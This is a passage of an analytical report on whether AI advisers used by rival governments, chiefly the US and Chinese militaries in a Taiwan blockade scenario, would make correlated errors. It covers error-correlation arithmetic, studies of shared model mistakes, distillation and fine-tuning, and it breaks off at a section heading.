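# Forces that decorrelate rival governments' AI advice

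## The worry about shared mistakes and the sceptical reply

Governments have begun to give officials language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, for drafting, analysis and planning. An AI adviser is a language model, with its instructions and data sources, that officials consult for assessments or recommendations. If two governments facing each other in a crisis both have AI advisers, the advisers may well have learned from much the same text, and a flaw in that text may appear in both. How much this matters depends on what makes the advisers differ: each side's own training data, China's political controls on AI, secret intelligence, and each government's instructions. It also depends on how often leaders would have made the same mistakes without AI.

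### How an AI adviser is built

Developers build an AI adviser in stages, and a mistake can enter at any of them. The first and largest stage of training is pre-training, in which the developer runs a vast body of text through the model, much of it from the public internet. At each point the model predicts the next word, and the training software adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, to make the correct word slightly more probable. Over trillions of words, the weights come to hold a great deal of information about the world, including whatever the text contained about naval blockades, Chinese politics and the history of the Taiwan Strait, and they also come to reflect the text's errors and gaps.

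Pre-training produces a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others adapt to particular uses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that only well-resourced organisations can afford to build the most advanced ones, so many applications are likely to run on a small number of similar models.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. It changes the model's weights, as pre-training does, but uses far less text. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions, partly by having people rate sample answers. A defence ministry could fine-tune the model further on examples from its doctrine, exercises or analysts' reports.

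The system prompt and retrieval change the model's input but leave its weights unchanged. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's question. It might identify the user as a naval planner or require a confidence level for every estimate. Retrieval means fetching documents from a database and adding them to the input. If an officer asks how long Taiwan could keep its power stations running under a blockade, the software might find a recent estimate of fuel stocks and insert it next to the question. The fuel figure in the answer probably comes from that document. The judgement about how soon the government would start rationing, and whether the public would put up with it, may come from pre-training, because the database has no document about that.

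### What the two militaries use

The Pentagon's main portal for these models, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026. A senior official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) said that by September some 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, and about half a million used it nearly every day. The military version of ChatGPT offers "chat, files, projects, and custom GPTs", which match the layers of an adviser fairly well. Files are documents the model can draw on, and a custom GPT is a version of the assistant with standing instructions that a user has written.

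GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified material, and officials mostly describe using it for office work. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, lists supply-chain management and market research for purchasing among Grok's intended uses.

Classified networks matter more for advice in a crisis. In May 2026 eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, agreed to deploy their AI there. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists intelligence among the purposes and includes a plan to "augment warfighter decision-making". That is vague, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) said it was unclear how the department would use the tools. In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said the department would extend the most advanced models to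 its secret and top-secret networks.

The American side has also moved from one supplier to several. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said it had been a mistake for the department to be "solely reliant on one model", Anthropic's. The two fell out because Anthropic insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of classified systems had switched to other companies' models by 10 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An article on the Air Force Personnel Center's website, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, presents the three models on GenAI.mil as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". A second and third opinion add less if the models tend to err on the same questions,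 and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of three leading American models largely coincided.

For China, the best public evidence is a year old and comes from procurement notices. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, reviewed six months of notices from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and found dozens that specified tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. This is a tiny share, since the army's platform posts around 25,000 notices a day. Still, PLA experts write about using DeepSeek throughout command, communications and intelligence. Others in the same institutions have doubts, and one complaint is that a smaller DeepSeek model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. A Reuters review that the Taipei Times carried in October 2025 found a dozen PLA tenders with signs of DeepSeek and one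 that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model.

Some of the reported uses come close to advice. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim. *Generative AI and Military Applications*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA, mentions reports of more modest uses of DeepSeek, in hospitals and soldier training.

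On this evidence, the two militaries run different foundation models. Any flaw their AI advisers share would therefore have to come from overlapping pre-training text, similar training methods, or training on other models' output.

The larger unknown is how much AI advice reaches national leaders. These accounts concern office staff, planners and users of battlefield software. They do not establish what a model contributes to the papers an American president or a Chinese leader reads, and the extent of China's deployment is a state secret. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that there is only "nascent evidence, at best" on how militaries will bring AI into their nuclear systems. But a model can affect the advice a leader receives even if the leader never uses it. One American official told Vincent that his staff must run every product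 through AI at least once before bringing it to him. If practices like that spread, a model's judgement could reach leaders in an ordinary briefing paper without their knowing it.

### A blockade of Taiwan

In *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024) describe a workshop they ran for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. They took technology and regional experts through an invented crisis in which China blockades Taiwan. The experts had a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military courses of action and explain their likely consequences.

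The experts wanted to know how the AI system had arrived at its recommendations and to compare them with the human specialists' views, rather than simply defer to it. The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that a group short of time might converge on the machine's view. One participant compared having an AI at the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. In another variant, American intelligence indicated that China had put an AI system deep into its own decision-making and taken the human out. The experts then found it very hard to judge China's intentions, because they could not tell whether a person or a machine had chosen each move. This matters for shared flaws because an adviser's mistake can mislead a government only as far as its officials give weight to the advice.

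Suppose Washington and Beijing each have an AI adviser, and both advisers overestimate how often a government gives way to a firm threat. Washington's adviser recommends sending merchant ships through the blockade under naval escort, because it predicts that China will let them pass. Beijing's adviser recommends firing warning shots, because it predicts that the Americans will turn back. Both governments then act on the same mistake at the same time. If their errors were independent, there would be a better chance that one government read the other correctly and held back, which may be enough to keep a crisis from growing. A shared flaw is also hard to detect, because an official who checks the advice against a second model with similar pre-training may get the same wrong answer.

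*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* supports the general mechanism behind the worry about shared mistakes. It warns that reliance on a few similar models brings shared biases and failures, and that overlapping training data could make this worse. *AI in Government*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about the models that governments adopt.

Tests on foreign-policy questions may have found a flaw that language models share. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, measured how often language models recommended escalation in a crisis. According to CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, all of them were more likely to recommend it to the United States, Britain and France than to Russia or China, a pattern that CSIS traces to the training data. It is uncertain how general this pattern is. Benjamin Jensen and Yasir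 Atalan returned to the research in May 2026, in CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, and attributed the tilt to "some systems". They also reported that China's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45 per cent of the time and that two American models, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were about as escalatory. Those models date from 2024, and both countries have since replaced them with much stronger ones.

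In a blockade like Carnegie's, leaders on either side would want answers to at least five questions:

- How would a fight go? They would need to know whether the American navy could break the blockade, how long it would take and how many ships each side would lose. Only a war would settle the matter.
- What do Taiwan's people want, and what would they resist? Opinion polls help with the first half. The second half concerns how people would behave under shortages and bombardment that few of them have experienced.
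- Is the rival preparing to strike? There is a fact of the matter here, and the rival is doing its best to hide it.
- What should we do next? This calls for a recommendation, so an error means something different: advice that serves the government's own aims worse than another available course would.
- Will the rival back down if pressed? The answer depends partly on what the rival expects in return, which makes it the easiest place for two matching errors to feed on each other.

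### The sceptical reply

A sceptic can accept that language models share flaws and still doubt that those flaws will lead rival governments to make many more mistakes in common. The argument has five premises, each relating mainly to one of the five questions.

1. Each government will fine-tune its adviser on its own material. American examples would come from American doctrine and war games, and Chinese examples from Chinese ones, so the two models' expectations about a fight in the strait should drift apart. PLA experts already describe DeepSeek, in Cheung and Lau's account, as a reasoning core with added layers for particular domains.

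2. China's conformity rules will shape the advice on one side only. These are the legal and technical requirements that public AI services keep to approved political content, and few subjects are more political in China than Taiwan. A model that has learned the official line on what Taiwan's people want should make mistakes that an American model does not. The premise needs those rules, or their effects, to reach models inside the army and the ministries, which are not public services.

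3. Each adviser will retrieve secret intelligence that the other side's adviser never receives. Intercepted messages and satellite images ought to count for more than old public text when the question is whether the rival is about to strike.

4. The two governments will write different instructions. One adviser's system prompt might set the aim of keeping Taiwan's ports open, and the other's the aim of keeping them shut. Even a single foundation model would then recommend different next steps to the two sides.

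5. Leaders and their analysts already share many errors. If officials in both capitals have studied the same crises and the same theories of deterrence, both may wrongly expect the rival to back down, and they would have done so before anyone built a language model.

The sceptic concludes that AI advisers will add little correlation between the two governments' errors. Error correlation measures how closely two advisers' errors vary together across questions. It is 1 when the errors rise and fall in perfect step and 0 when they have no linear relation. Added correlation is the error correlation between the two governments' judgements with AI advisers, minus what it would be without them. The sceptic expects fine-tuning, conformity rules, secret intelligence and separate instructions to keep the first figure low. The shared education of leaders raises the second. To take invented numbers,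 if the governments' errors correlate at 0.45 with AI advisers and would have correlated at 0.40 without them, the advisers have added only 0.05. The added correlation could even be negative, if AI advice led two governments that used to make the same mistakes to make different ones.

The sceptic does not need all five premises, because one force would be enough if it strongly decorrelated the advice on the questions that decide a crisis. But a force may decorrelate advice on some questions and not others. For example, secret intelligence might correct both sides' views of troop movements without changing their shared belief about how people behave under threat.

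Published work lends some support to parts of the reply. In CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a study of simulated crises, the level of AI capability had no observable effect on strategy, which fits the idea that strategy depends mostly on human habits. This is weak evidence for the sceptic, though, because two advisers with the same flaw might still mislead both players even if a game shows no overall change in strategy. *Waltzing into uncertainty* comes closer to arguing directly for divergence. It contends that Russia and the West understand deterrence differently and that AI systems are likely to amplify the difference, which its author regards as a danger. So the sceptic could be right about correlation and the advice could still be bad for peace, since two governments can also blunder into war by misreading each other in different ways.

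There is better evidence that models differ from one another. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) found systematic differences among Claude, GPT and Gemini in simulated nuclear crises, including an optimism bias in GPT. Jensen and Atalan report that DeepSeek stood out among seven American and Chinese models in a study of nuclear decisions, recommending the use of nuclear weapons in more than 10 per cent of crisis scenarios.

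Differences like these may only be level shifts, in which all of one adviser's answers differ from the other's by a constant amount. If so, they support the sceptic less than they seem to. If Beijing's adviser put every estimate of the chance of war ten points higher than Washington's did, the two would disagree on every question, yet their errors would still rise and fall together, with a correlation of exactly 1. Similarly, a model that recommends nuclear use more often than its rivals may still make its worst errors in the same scenarios as they do. Settling this requires comparing the two models' errors on each of a set of questions with known answers, rather than counting their recommendations.

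## What correlated errors are and how large they are between models

Much of the published work on how similar language models are uses questions that have no right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models from different companies give strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. No metaphor is the correct one, so the similarity cannot count as a shared mistake. Its size is also in dispute. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original study compared replies to one prompt with replies to unrelated prompts, and any two replies to the same prompt will have much in common. Some similarity remained when they used a stricter comparison.

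### Answers, errors and actions

Advisers giving the same answer, advisers making the same error, and governments taking matching actions are three different things, though they are easily confused. Suppose an officer in each capital asks how long Taiwan could hold out under a blockade before its government sought terms. Washington's adviser gives a two-line answer estimating about sixteen weeks, with moderate confidence. Beijing's adviser writes three pages in official language about fuel stocks and the island's "separatist authorities", and estimates fifteen to seventeen weeks. If Taiwan would actually hold out for forty weeks, both advisers have made the same error, although their texts have almost no wording in common. Political rules on vocabulary could make the two documents look even less alike without changing either estimate.

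Models that agree strongly may make very little error. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared seven models' forecasts for 104 football matches and found an average pairwise correlation of 0.943 between their probabilities. Much of that correlation could come from accurate knowledge that all the models share, such as which teams are strong. Advisers whose answers are close to the truth will also agree closely with one another, whether or not their remaining errors are correlated.

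Disagreement between models is also unreliable evidence that their errors are independent. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) found that replacing one model with another changed the level of support on questions from United Nations votes by almost 60 percentage points. But these questions have no correct answers against which to measure error, and much of the gap may exist because some models tend to agree more than others across questions.

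Governments' actions are even less direct evidence of correlated errors. In the blockade example, the same mistake about threats led Washington to send escorts and Beijing to fire warning shots. Two governments might also take the same step for good reasons, as when each mobilises because it has correctly seen the other mobilising.

### Dividing an error into parts

Let an adviser's error on a question be its answer minus the true value, and let both advisers answer a long list of questions. Each error then has three parts:

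error = common component + national component + noise

The common component is the part of the error that both sides' advisers share on that question, perhaps because both learned from the same mistaken books. The national component comes from one side's own training, data or instructions. Noise varies from run to run, so a model asked the same question twice may give different figures.

Variance measures how much a quantity moves around its average from question to question (it is the average squared distance from that average). If the parts of the error are unrelated to one another, their variances add up to the variance of the whole. The two advisers' errors move together only through the common component. So, if both advisers' errors are equally variable,

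error correlation = common variance ÷ total variance

If the common variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.5, with no national component, the correlation is 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67. Giving each adviser an independent national component with a variance of 0.5 raises the total variance to 2 and lowers the correlation to 0.50. Halving the original correlation to 0.33 requires a total variance of 3, and therefore a national variance of 1.5, which is 1.5 times the common variance.

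Whatever the starting correlation, halving it by adding national error requires new variance equal to all the error variance that was there before, so the advice becomes more independent but much less accurate. Removing three quarters of the common variance, leaving 0.25, would also bring the correlation to 0.33 (0.25 ÷ 0.75), but it would halve each adviser's error variance instead of doubling it. Good secret intelligence might work this way, while conformity rules seem more likely to add error. Two forces could therefore lower the correlation equally and have opposite effects on how often governments misjudge each other.

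Some forces act on one side only, as conformity rules do. The correlation is then the common variance divided by the square root of the product of the two advisers' total variances, and it falls more slowly. With a common variance of 1 and noise of 0.5, as before:

| Variance of the national component | Correlation if both advisers have one | Correlation if only one adviser has one |
|---|---|---|
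| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A purely Chinese influence would need a variance four and a half times that of the common part to halve the correlation.

The table assumes that the two national components are unrelated. If American and Chinese doctrine share some ideas, part of the error that looks national is really common to both. Role-relative errors, such as each adviser overrating its own side, could pull the two errors in opposite directions and lower the correlation faster. Noise can also make the advisers' errors seem more independent than they are. If both staffs took the care to ask their advisers the same question twenty times and average the replies, they would remove most of the noise, and the correlation between the two governments' errors in the first example would climb from 0.67 to nearly 1.

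### Level shifts and the direction of error

A level shift does not change the correlation, because correlation compares each error with that adviser's own average error, and the shift moves both by the same amount. It can still change how often both governments err in the same direction, which is what matters for whether both overestimate the power of a threat. If errors follow a bell curve and average zero, two advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.67 err in the same direction on 73 per cent of questions, against 50 per cent if their errors are unrelated. If their errors are instead unrelated but both sets are shifted upwards by one standard deviation, each adviser overestimates on 84 per cent of questions. Both overestimate on 71 per cent and both underestimate on 3 per cent, so they again err in the same direction on 73 per cent (figures are rounded), although the correlation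 is zero.

Shifts in opposite directions support the sceptic's case because they make two advisers less likely to err in the same direction. If the advisers' errors correlate at 0.67, but one adviser's answers average a standard deviation too high and the other's a standard deviation too low, they err in the same direction on less than a third of questions.

The three models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* all overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. The correlation between their errors does not reflect this shared bias.

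### Tests with an answer key

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of shared errors. It uses two public leaderboards that record models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions. One, from the company Hugging Face, covers 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford University's Helm, covers 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so models picking among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60 per cent of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, random picking would produce a match about 13 per cent of the time, and the average pair matched 42 per cent of the time.

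In a further test, 20 models rated how well the résumé matched the job description in each of 1,800 pairs. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand and counted a model's difference from the human rating as its error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. The task is closer to judgement than an exam is, but any oddity in the human ratings affects every model's measured error in the same way, which raises the correlation.

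Buying from a different company makes little difference. On Helm, two models from the same company matched on their wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Accuracy mattered more. The regression predicts a match rate of about 74 per cent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Governments now use much stronger models than the ones in this survey, so the rate could be higher today.

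Accurate models agree a good deal simply because both are usually right, and a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built one that they call CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of ten-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would give the same answer about 81 per cent of the time, nearly always because both were right. If they instead agree 90 per cent of the time, CAPA is 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47. A CAPA of zero means that the models agree no more often than independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities a model gives to all the options, not only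 its top choice.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both question sets, and this trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly. The results cover only multiple-choice questions because CAPA, the similarity measure, requires a fixed list of options.

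Two advisers can make fewer joint mistakes even when their errors are more correlated. If each is wrong on 30 per cent of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 17 per cent. If each is wrong on 10 per cent and the correlation is 0.6, both are wrong on about 6 per cent. Progress in AI may therefore make shared mistakes rarer. But independent advisers with the same 10 per cent error rate would both be wrong on only 1 per cent of questions, so a better model can still be less useful for catching its rival's mistakes.

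How poor a check is clearest in Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Kohli gave nine models from seven developers pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. Over 1,000 items the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Kohli then converted the correlation into a number of independent votes:

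effective votes = number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × average correlation)

By this measure, the nine models are equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or 2.18, independent models. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right on 72 per cent of items, which was not meaningfully better than the best single model. Independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, so a ministry that treats a second and third opinion as confirmation could be misled.

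Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and making the replies more random each changed the average correlation by less than 0.01. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Similar tests on other sentences and on choosing the better of two replies gave between 2.0 and 2.5 effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) applied the same formula to product labels for online shops and got about 2.6 effective votes from 21 set-ups. The average correlation there was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 across families.

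### Shared flaws or hard questions

Some of this correlation comes from the questions. If a test mixes easy and hard questions, two unrelated models will both tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard data using a standard model from educational testing, which gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. When they measured correlation beyond what difficulty and ability would predict, much of the excess disappeared, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

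Jo and colleagues also found a serious weakness in the method, so the result supports the sceptic less than it seems to. The method treats a question as hard if models fail it. If every model in the data has the same flaw, the questions that expose the flaw will be labelled hard, leaving no correlation to explain. When they ran the method on OpenAI's models alone, which one would expect to be similar, the correlation fell to the level of noise. It returned as they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models in the Helm data were independent or too similar for the method to test. In the more varied Hugging Face data, the models grouped more by developer than by what they were good at, and Jo and colleagues conclude that some shared error there is real.

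When estimating how much AI adds to the correlation between rival governments' errors, it is reasonable to control for how hard each question is for people. A question that is hard for both leaders and language models would raise the correlation even without AI, so it largely cancels out of the added correlation, while one that is hard only for the models does not. Kohli measured human difficulty by how much the 100 human judges disagreed on each item. It accounted for only 7 per cent of the gap between the panel's real accuracy and that of independent voters, or 14 per cent with a finer scale. But the judges were ordinary annotators reading short sentences, and questions about a blockade may be hard for strategists and models in much more similar ways.

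### Forecasts of real events

One objection is that none of these tests resembles a crisis. An exam question has a settled answer that someone has written down, perhaps many times, and two models may share a mistake because both were trained on the same inaccurate page. Their training data can't contain the answer to whether Beijing will back down next week, and Beijing has strong reasons to hide it. It is unclear whether this makes shared errors more or less likely. Without specific evidence, two models might give different answers, or both might rely on the same general ideas about how states behave.

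*The Oracle's Fingerprint* partly answers the objection because its questions concerned real events. It gave three American models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the title and background of 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved between 2019 and 2025. A model's error was the probability it gave for yes minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude. Some models' training data may have included the outcomes, but leaving out the 154 questions that all three got right very confidently barely changed the average. Geopolitics was the largest group among the questions the study sorted by topic.

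The correlation of 0.77 is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it looks, because the same outcome enters both errors. If the event happens, every forecast below 100% is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above zero is too high. If two forecasters picked probabilities at random, independently of each other, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and half the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.80. Real models do better than random numbers, so 0.80 is not the right benchmark for them, but the example shows that errors can be highly correlated on this measure without any shared flaw.

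Two other findings are better grounds for suspecting one. All three models leaned towards yes. Human forecasters on the site also had about half the average squared error of the best model, so the events could be predicted better than the models predicted them, though part of the humans' advantage probably came from news that the models never saw.

Even so, this forecasting differs a good deal from advising a government in a crisis. The models were American and are now old. They estimated the probabilities of single events. A government in a blockade also wants a recommendation, and its rival will react to whatever it does.

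*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) is closer to this report's subject. Nemkova gave two American models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, only a country's name and the dates of a 30-day period, and asked them to predict whether deaths in the country's conflicts would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level in that period. She grouped the 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event. In the seven least-covered countries, among them Myanmar and Somalia, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases. In the four most-covered, Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, GPT-4o never predicted escalation in 120 cases, so it missed all five that occurred. A simple statistical formula based on recent events, without the country's name, did better overall than either model.

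Nemkova does not report an error correlation, but the published scores let us calculate one for the least-covered countries. GPT-4o was wrong in 134 of the 210 cases, and Llama was also wrong in 113 of those, which gives a correlation of about 0.29. Llama answered yes every time in these countries and GPT-4o about two-thirds of the time, so all the shared errors were false alarms. Taiwan is at peace and much written about, so it would presumably belong with the countries where GPT-4o never answered yes.

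### American and Chinese models

The most relevant pairing here is an American model with a Chinese one, which Li, Li and Cong (2026) measure most directly in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. They gave four versions of Anthropic's Claude and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket, with no documents to consult. They then correlated the models' squared errors to see whether two models miss badly on the same questions. For Claude paired with Qwen, the correlation was 0.32 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 and 0.53 on those resolved after June 2025. For two versions of Claude, it was 0.53 on the earlier questions and 0.75 on the later ones.

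The rise probably has to do with memorized outcomes. Qwen2.5's training data ends in October 2023, so on many of the earlier questions Claude's training data could have included the outcome when Qwen's could not. This was less likely on the later questions. In a live crisis no model has seen the outcome, so 0.53 is the more relevant figure. It is still a rough guide, partly because a surprising event raises every model's squared error, which accounts for some of the correlation. Only 34 of the later questions were about geopolitics. These Qwen models were also weak forecasters. The larger did no better than someone who gave every question the same average probability, and the smaller did worse. If stronger models make more similar errors, a current Chinese model's errors might correlate more strongly with Claude's.

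Other results suggest that nationality is a poor guide to which models resemble each other. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same retrieved evidence on 113 forecasting questions. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave forecasts close to those of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The forecasts of the American model Grok 4 differed more, which they suggest may be due to its pre-training. Among Kohli's nine models, China's DeepSeek-V3 and France's Mistral Large 3 had an error correlation of 0.56, higher than that between two OpenAI models. The least correlated pair Kohli picks out, at 0.16, was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, both American. Two militaries that adapted the same open model would start with more correlated errors than these pairs from separate developers, since both versions would inherit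 the original model's errors.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, could raise the baseline correlation of errors even between models from separate developers. If a Chinese company trains its model on an American model's answers, the Chinese model learns the wrong answers along with the right ones, and the two models come to share errors that used to be separate.

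The clearest evidence that student models pick up their teachers' mistakes comes from physics. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) trained small models to classify sprays of particles, with and without a teacher. In all 30 pairings, the student trained with a teacher repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the one trained without. It also made fewer mistakes overall, so distillation can both improve an adviser and raise its error correlation with a rival. In language models, whether a student picks up a mistake can depend on the training method. In one of the experiments in *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher sometimes wrote a product code that appeared nowhere in its input. The student invented codes in 12 per cent of samples when trained one way and in none when trained another way.

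It is uncertain how far distillation has already made American and Chinese models alike. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) found high degrees of distillation in most models it tested, but not in Claude, Gemini or China's Doubao. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models' habits in customer-service tasks, such as looking up a booking again before cancelling it, with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest model from outside Anthropic was Kimi-K2, which matched Claude Sonnet on optional steps like that one more often than Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 did. In a controlled test, distillation moved a student model's habits towards its teacher's and away from those of an unrelated model. Distillation could therefore explain Kimi-K2's resemblance to Claude, but so could similar training data. Shared customer-service habits are also weak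 evidence that the models would misjudge Beijing in the same way.

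## Fine-tuning models for one nation's use

The sceptic's first premise is that each government will fine-tune its adviser on its own doctrine, war games and past assessments, and that this will make the advice differ. To lower the correlation between the advisers' errors, the training has to change those errors by different amounts on different questions, because shifting them all by the same amount leaves the correlation unchanged. Training could also lower the correlation by removing shared errors, but then the material has to show where the shared belief is wrong.

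Whether a national tilt amounts to a level shift, meaning the same shift on every question, depends on the list of questions. Suppose tuning shifts an adviser's answers by a fixed amount on the half of the questions that concern China and leaves the rest alone. This adds variance equal to a quarter of the square of that amount. If the rival's tuning affects an unrelated half, halving the correlation between the two advisers' errors requires adding as much variance as each adviser's errors already had, so the shift must be twice the standard deviation of those earlier errors. If both tunings affect the same half in opposite directions, because each adviser now favours its own side, a much smaller shift is enough: one standard deviation if the correlation starts at 0.67. But in a crisis over Taiwan, nearly every question concerns China, so the tilt is almost the same on all of them. The correlation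 then hardly changes, although the two advisers will err in the same direction less often.

### What fine-tuning changes and what it leaves

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually complete public account of how to train a military model. Working in South Korea, the researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese foundation model, on American doctrine. First they continued its pre-training on about 107 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of manuals and government documents. Then they fine-tuned it on 255,000 questions and answers that other models had generated from doctrine and from ten years of official defence news. Finally, they used preference training, in which the developer shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and adjusts its weights to make the better one more probable. They produced the worse answers by machine, but a defence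 ministry could have its officers rate answers instead.

At every stage, the developers mixed in general material to preserve the model's other abilities. The preference stage used about 19,000 military pairs and 273,000 general ones. The finished model did well on defence questions and stayed competitive on general tests. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (2025), a French project that adapted Mistral-7B to defence, had a similar result. Any ministry would want its adviser to keep general knowledge such as geography, but training that preserves this knowledge probably also preserves the model's general mistakes, including any mistaken beliefs about how wars end.

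Park and colleagues drew their test questions and reference answers from the same kinds of documents as the training material, so good scores do not show that the model's military judgement has improved. If a manual is wrong about how a blockade would go, a model that has learned the mistake will be marked correct.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the usual shortcut in fine-tuning, leaves the foundation model's existing weights unchanged and trains small additional sets of numbers alongside them. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) says LoRA appeals to Chinese military researchers because it lets them cheaply teach a model their terminology while preserving its core abilities.

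Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether pre-training or fine-tuning has more influence on a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two foundation models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of examples, three times per set. Then they measured 32 biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the question pulls the answer towards it. Models with the same pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning examples, and the result held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. However, the groups were only loosely separated. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, grouping by foundation model scored 0.10 and grouping by fine-tuning data scored 0.03.

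Given this result, if both militaries adapt the same open model, their advisers will probably keep many of the same biases. If they adapt different models, the biases may differ even before any national tuning, to the extent that the pre-training differed. However, Itzhak and colleagues used small, older models and general-purpose examples, and tuning on a large body of doctrine might change a model's biases more.

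Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, also studied models tuned from one base. They fine-tuned eight language models for each of four sorting tasks, such as labelling financial news as positive, neutral or negative. If the tuned version of a foundation model made many errors on one task, versions tuned for the other tasks tended to as well, although sorting news by topic fitted this pattern less well. But the researchers compared average error rates on different tasks, so their result can't show whether two models tuned from one base fail on the same questions.

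Their other test did compare errors on the same questions. They tuned all eight models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2, on one set of financial news sentences, and found widespread correlation between the models' errors on another set. Hard or badly labelled sentences could explain some of this, and so could the shared tuning data. If the tuning data is responsible, two militaries that tune their AI advisers on the same public defence news may increase the number of errors those advisers share.

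None of these studies tested whether tuning a model for one nation's use makes its errors less correlated with those of a model tuned for a rival. A researcher could do so by tuning one copy of a foundation model on American military material and another on Chinese military material, asking both the same answerable questions, and checking whether their errors are less correlated than those from separate runs of the original model. The closest thing to a baseline is Kim and colleagues' survey, which found higher error correlation between models with the same base architecture.

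### Which side a model takes

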